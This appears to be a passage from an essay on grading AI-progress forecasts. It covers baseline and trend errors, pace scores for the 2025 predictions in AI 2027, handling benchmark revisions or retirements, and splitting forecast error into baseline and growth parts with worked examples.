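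The trial follow-up by Parry and colleagues comes closest to a null result. Nearly half of the respondents didn't change their risk estimate after learning that their forecast of the trial was wrong. Before that, the respondents who had predicted the trial best gave a median risk of 0.18%, compared with 0.3% for all respondents. This difference is small compared with the range of opinion in both groups.

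On this evidence, the best-supported explanation for the errors is that forecasters misjudged the trend. Old baselines make the errors worse when a record is broken during a survey. Nobody has properly tested how much anchoring adds to the errors.

Forecasts can also be too high. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reviews a survey of predictions for 2025. Models improved faster than the combined forecast on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges. But Daniel Kokotajlo, who led *AI 2027*, did worst on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, because he had expected faster progress. Another forecaster overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified.

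### Grading the pace of progress

Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland also graded the predictions for 2025 in *AI 2027*. They estimated that progress on its quantitative measures was roughly 65% of the predicted pace. To calculate a pace score like this, graders compare each measure's actual change with its predicted change, then combine the results.

The result depends on which measures go in. Take an invented forecast with three:

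| Measure | Start | Forecast | Actual | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding benchmark | 50% | 80% | 68% | 60% |
| Time horizon | 1 hour | 4 hours | 2 hours | 50% |
| Company revenue | $5 billion | $10 billion | $10 billion | 100% |

The average pace is 70%, or 55% without revenue. The 50% figure for time horizon is based on doublings: the forecast was for two, and one occurred. Measured in hours, the horizon grew by one hour instead of the predicted three, or 33%, which lowers the overall average from 70% to 64%.

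An error in the starting score also changes the grade. If the coding model would have scored 56% at the start with a better harness, it actually gained 12 of the predicted 24 points, and the pace for that measure drops from 60% to 50%.

The grade also doesn't convert directly into a delay. At 65% of the predicted pace, a two-year wait would last about three years if every measure mattered equally and the pace stayed the same. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that the forecasters' own timelines had become slightly shorter by August 2026. Anyone publishing a pace score should choose the measures and their weights before the results are known, and report each measure's score alongside the average.

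### Writing a question that can be graded

A survey writer can prevent most of these problems before the first respondent answers:

1. **Date and save the baseline.** Record the score, the model and its release date, the benchmark version and the harness, and keep a copy of the source. Ask the testers whether newer results are waiting for publication.
2. **Name the snapshot that settles the question.** For example, the question could use METR's chart as it stands on 31 January 2027, for models released by 31 December 2026. The extra month allows for reporting lag.
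3. **Say what happens if the benchmark changes.** Give one rule for a revision and another for a withdrawal.
4. **Update respondents before closing.** Keep their first answers as well as the revised ones.
5. **Score the baseline and the trend separately.**

When a benchmark's owner revises it, the simplest rule is to settle the question on the old version, if somebody will still run it. Otherwise the forecast has to be converted, for example by multiplying it by the ratio of the baseline model's new score to its old one. The revision of GPT-5's horizon from 138 to 214 minutes would turn a forecast of eight hours into one of 12.4 hours.

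Cancelling a question when its benchmark disappears can bias a survey's results, because owners tend to retire benchmarks that models have outgrown. Manifold includes a clause that allows its question to end without a result in this case. Suppose a survey has ten questions and models beat the forecast on five. If three of those five benchmarks close because they are saturated, cancelling their questions leaves two beaten forecasts out of seven, and the forecasters look too optimistic about AI. It would be better to treat the last valid score as a minimum, which still settles any question whose target the models had already passed.

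A source can also keep publishing figures that can no longer settle a question. An informal poll of METR staff, which a trader posted under the Manifold question, gave an average probability of 68% that the 50% horizon would pass 16 hours by the end of 2026, and 29% that it would pass 32 hours. The poll assumed that METR would still be reporting a comparable measure. METR now marks figures above 16 hours as unreliable, so on the task suite it used then, whether the measured horizon passed 32 hours might have depended mostly on noise.

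When a record is broken during a survey, the organisers can send respondents the new figure and give them a few more days. They can also use the update to measure anchoring. If the Institute had told a random half of its panel about Mythos Preview on 8 May and the rest on 11 May, the difference between the two halves' forecasts on 10 May would have shown how much the baseline affects the answer.

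Scoring the two errors separately requires one more question at the start: what does the respondent think the best score is today? If she accepts the supplied figure, her total error in doublings splits into two parts:

log2(outcome / forecast) = log2(true start / supplied start) + log2(actual growth / forecast growth)

Suppose the best 80% horizon at the end of 2026 turns out to be eight hours. The experts' median forecast of 3.4 hours would be 1.23 doublings too low. The baseline of 1.5 hours instead of 3.1 would account for 1.05 of those doublings and underestimated growth would account for 0.19, so the experts would mainly have needed a newer baseline. If the outcome were 20 hours, the baseline error would still be 1.05 doublings, but the growth error would be 1.51, so the experts would also have to change their view of how fast AI is improving.
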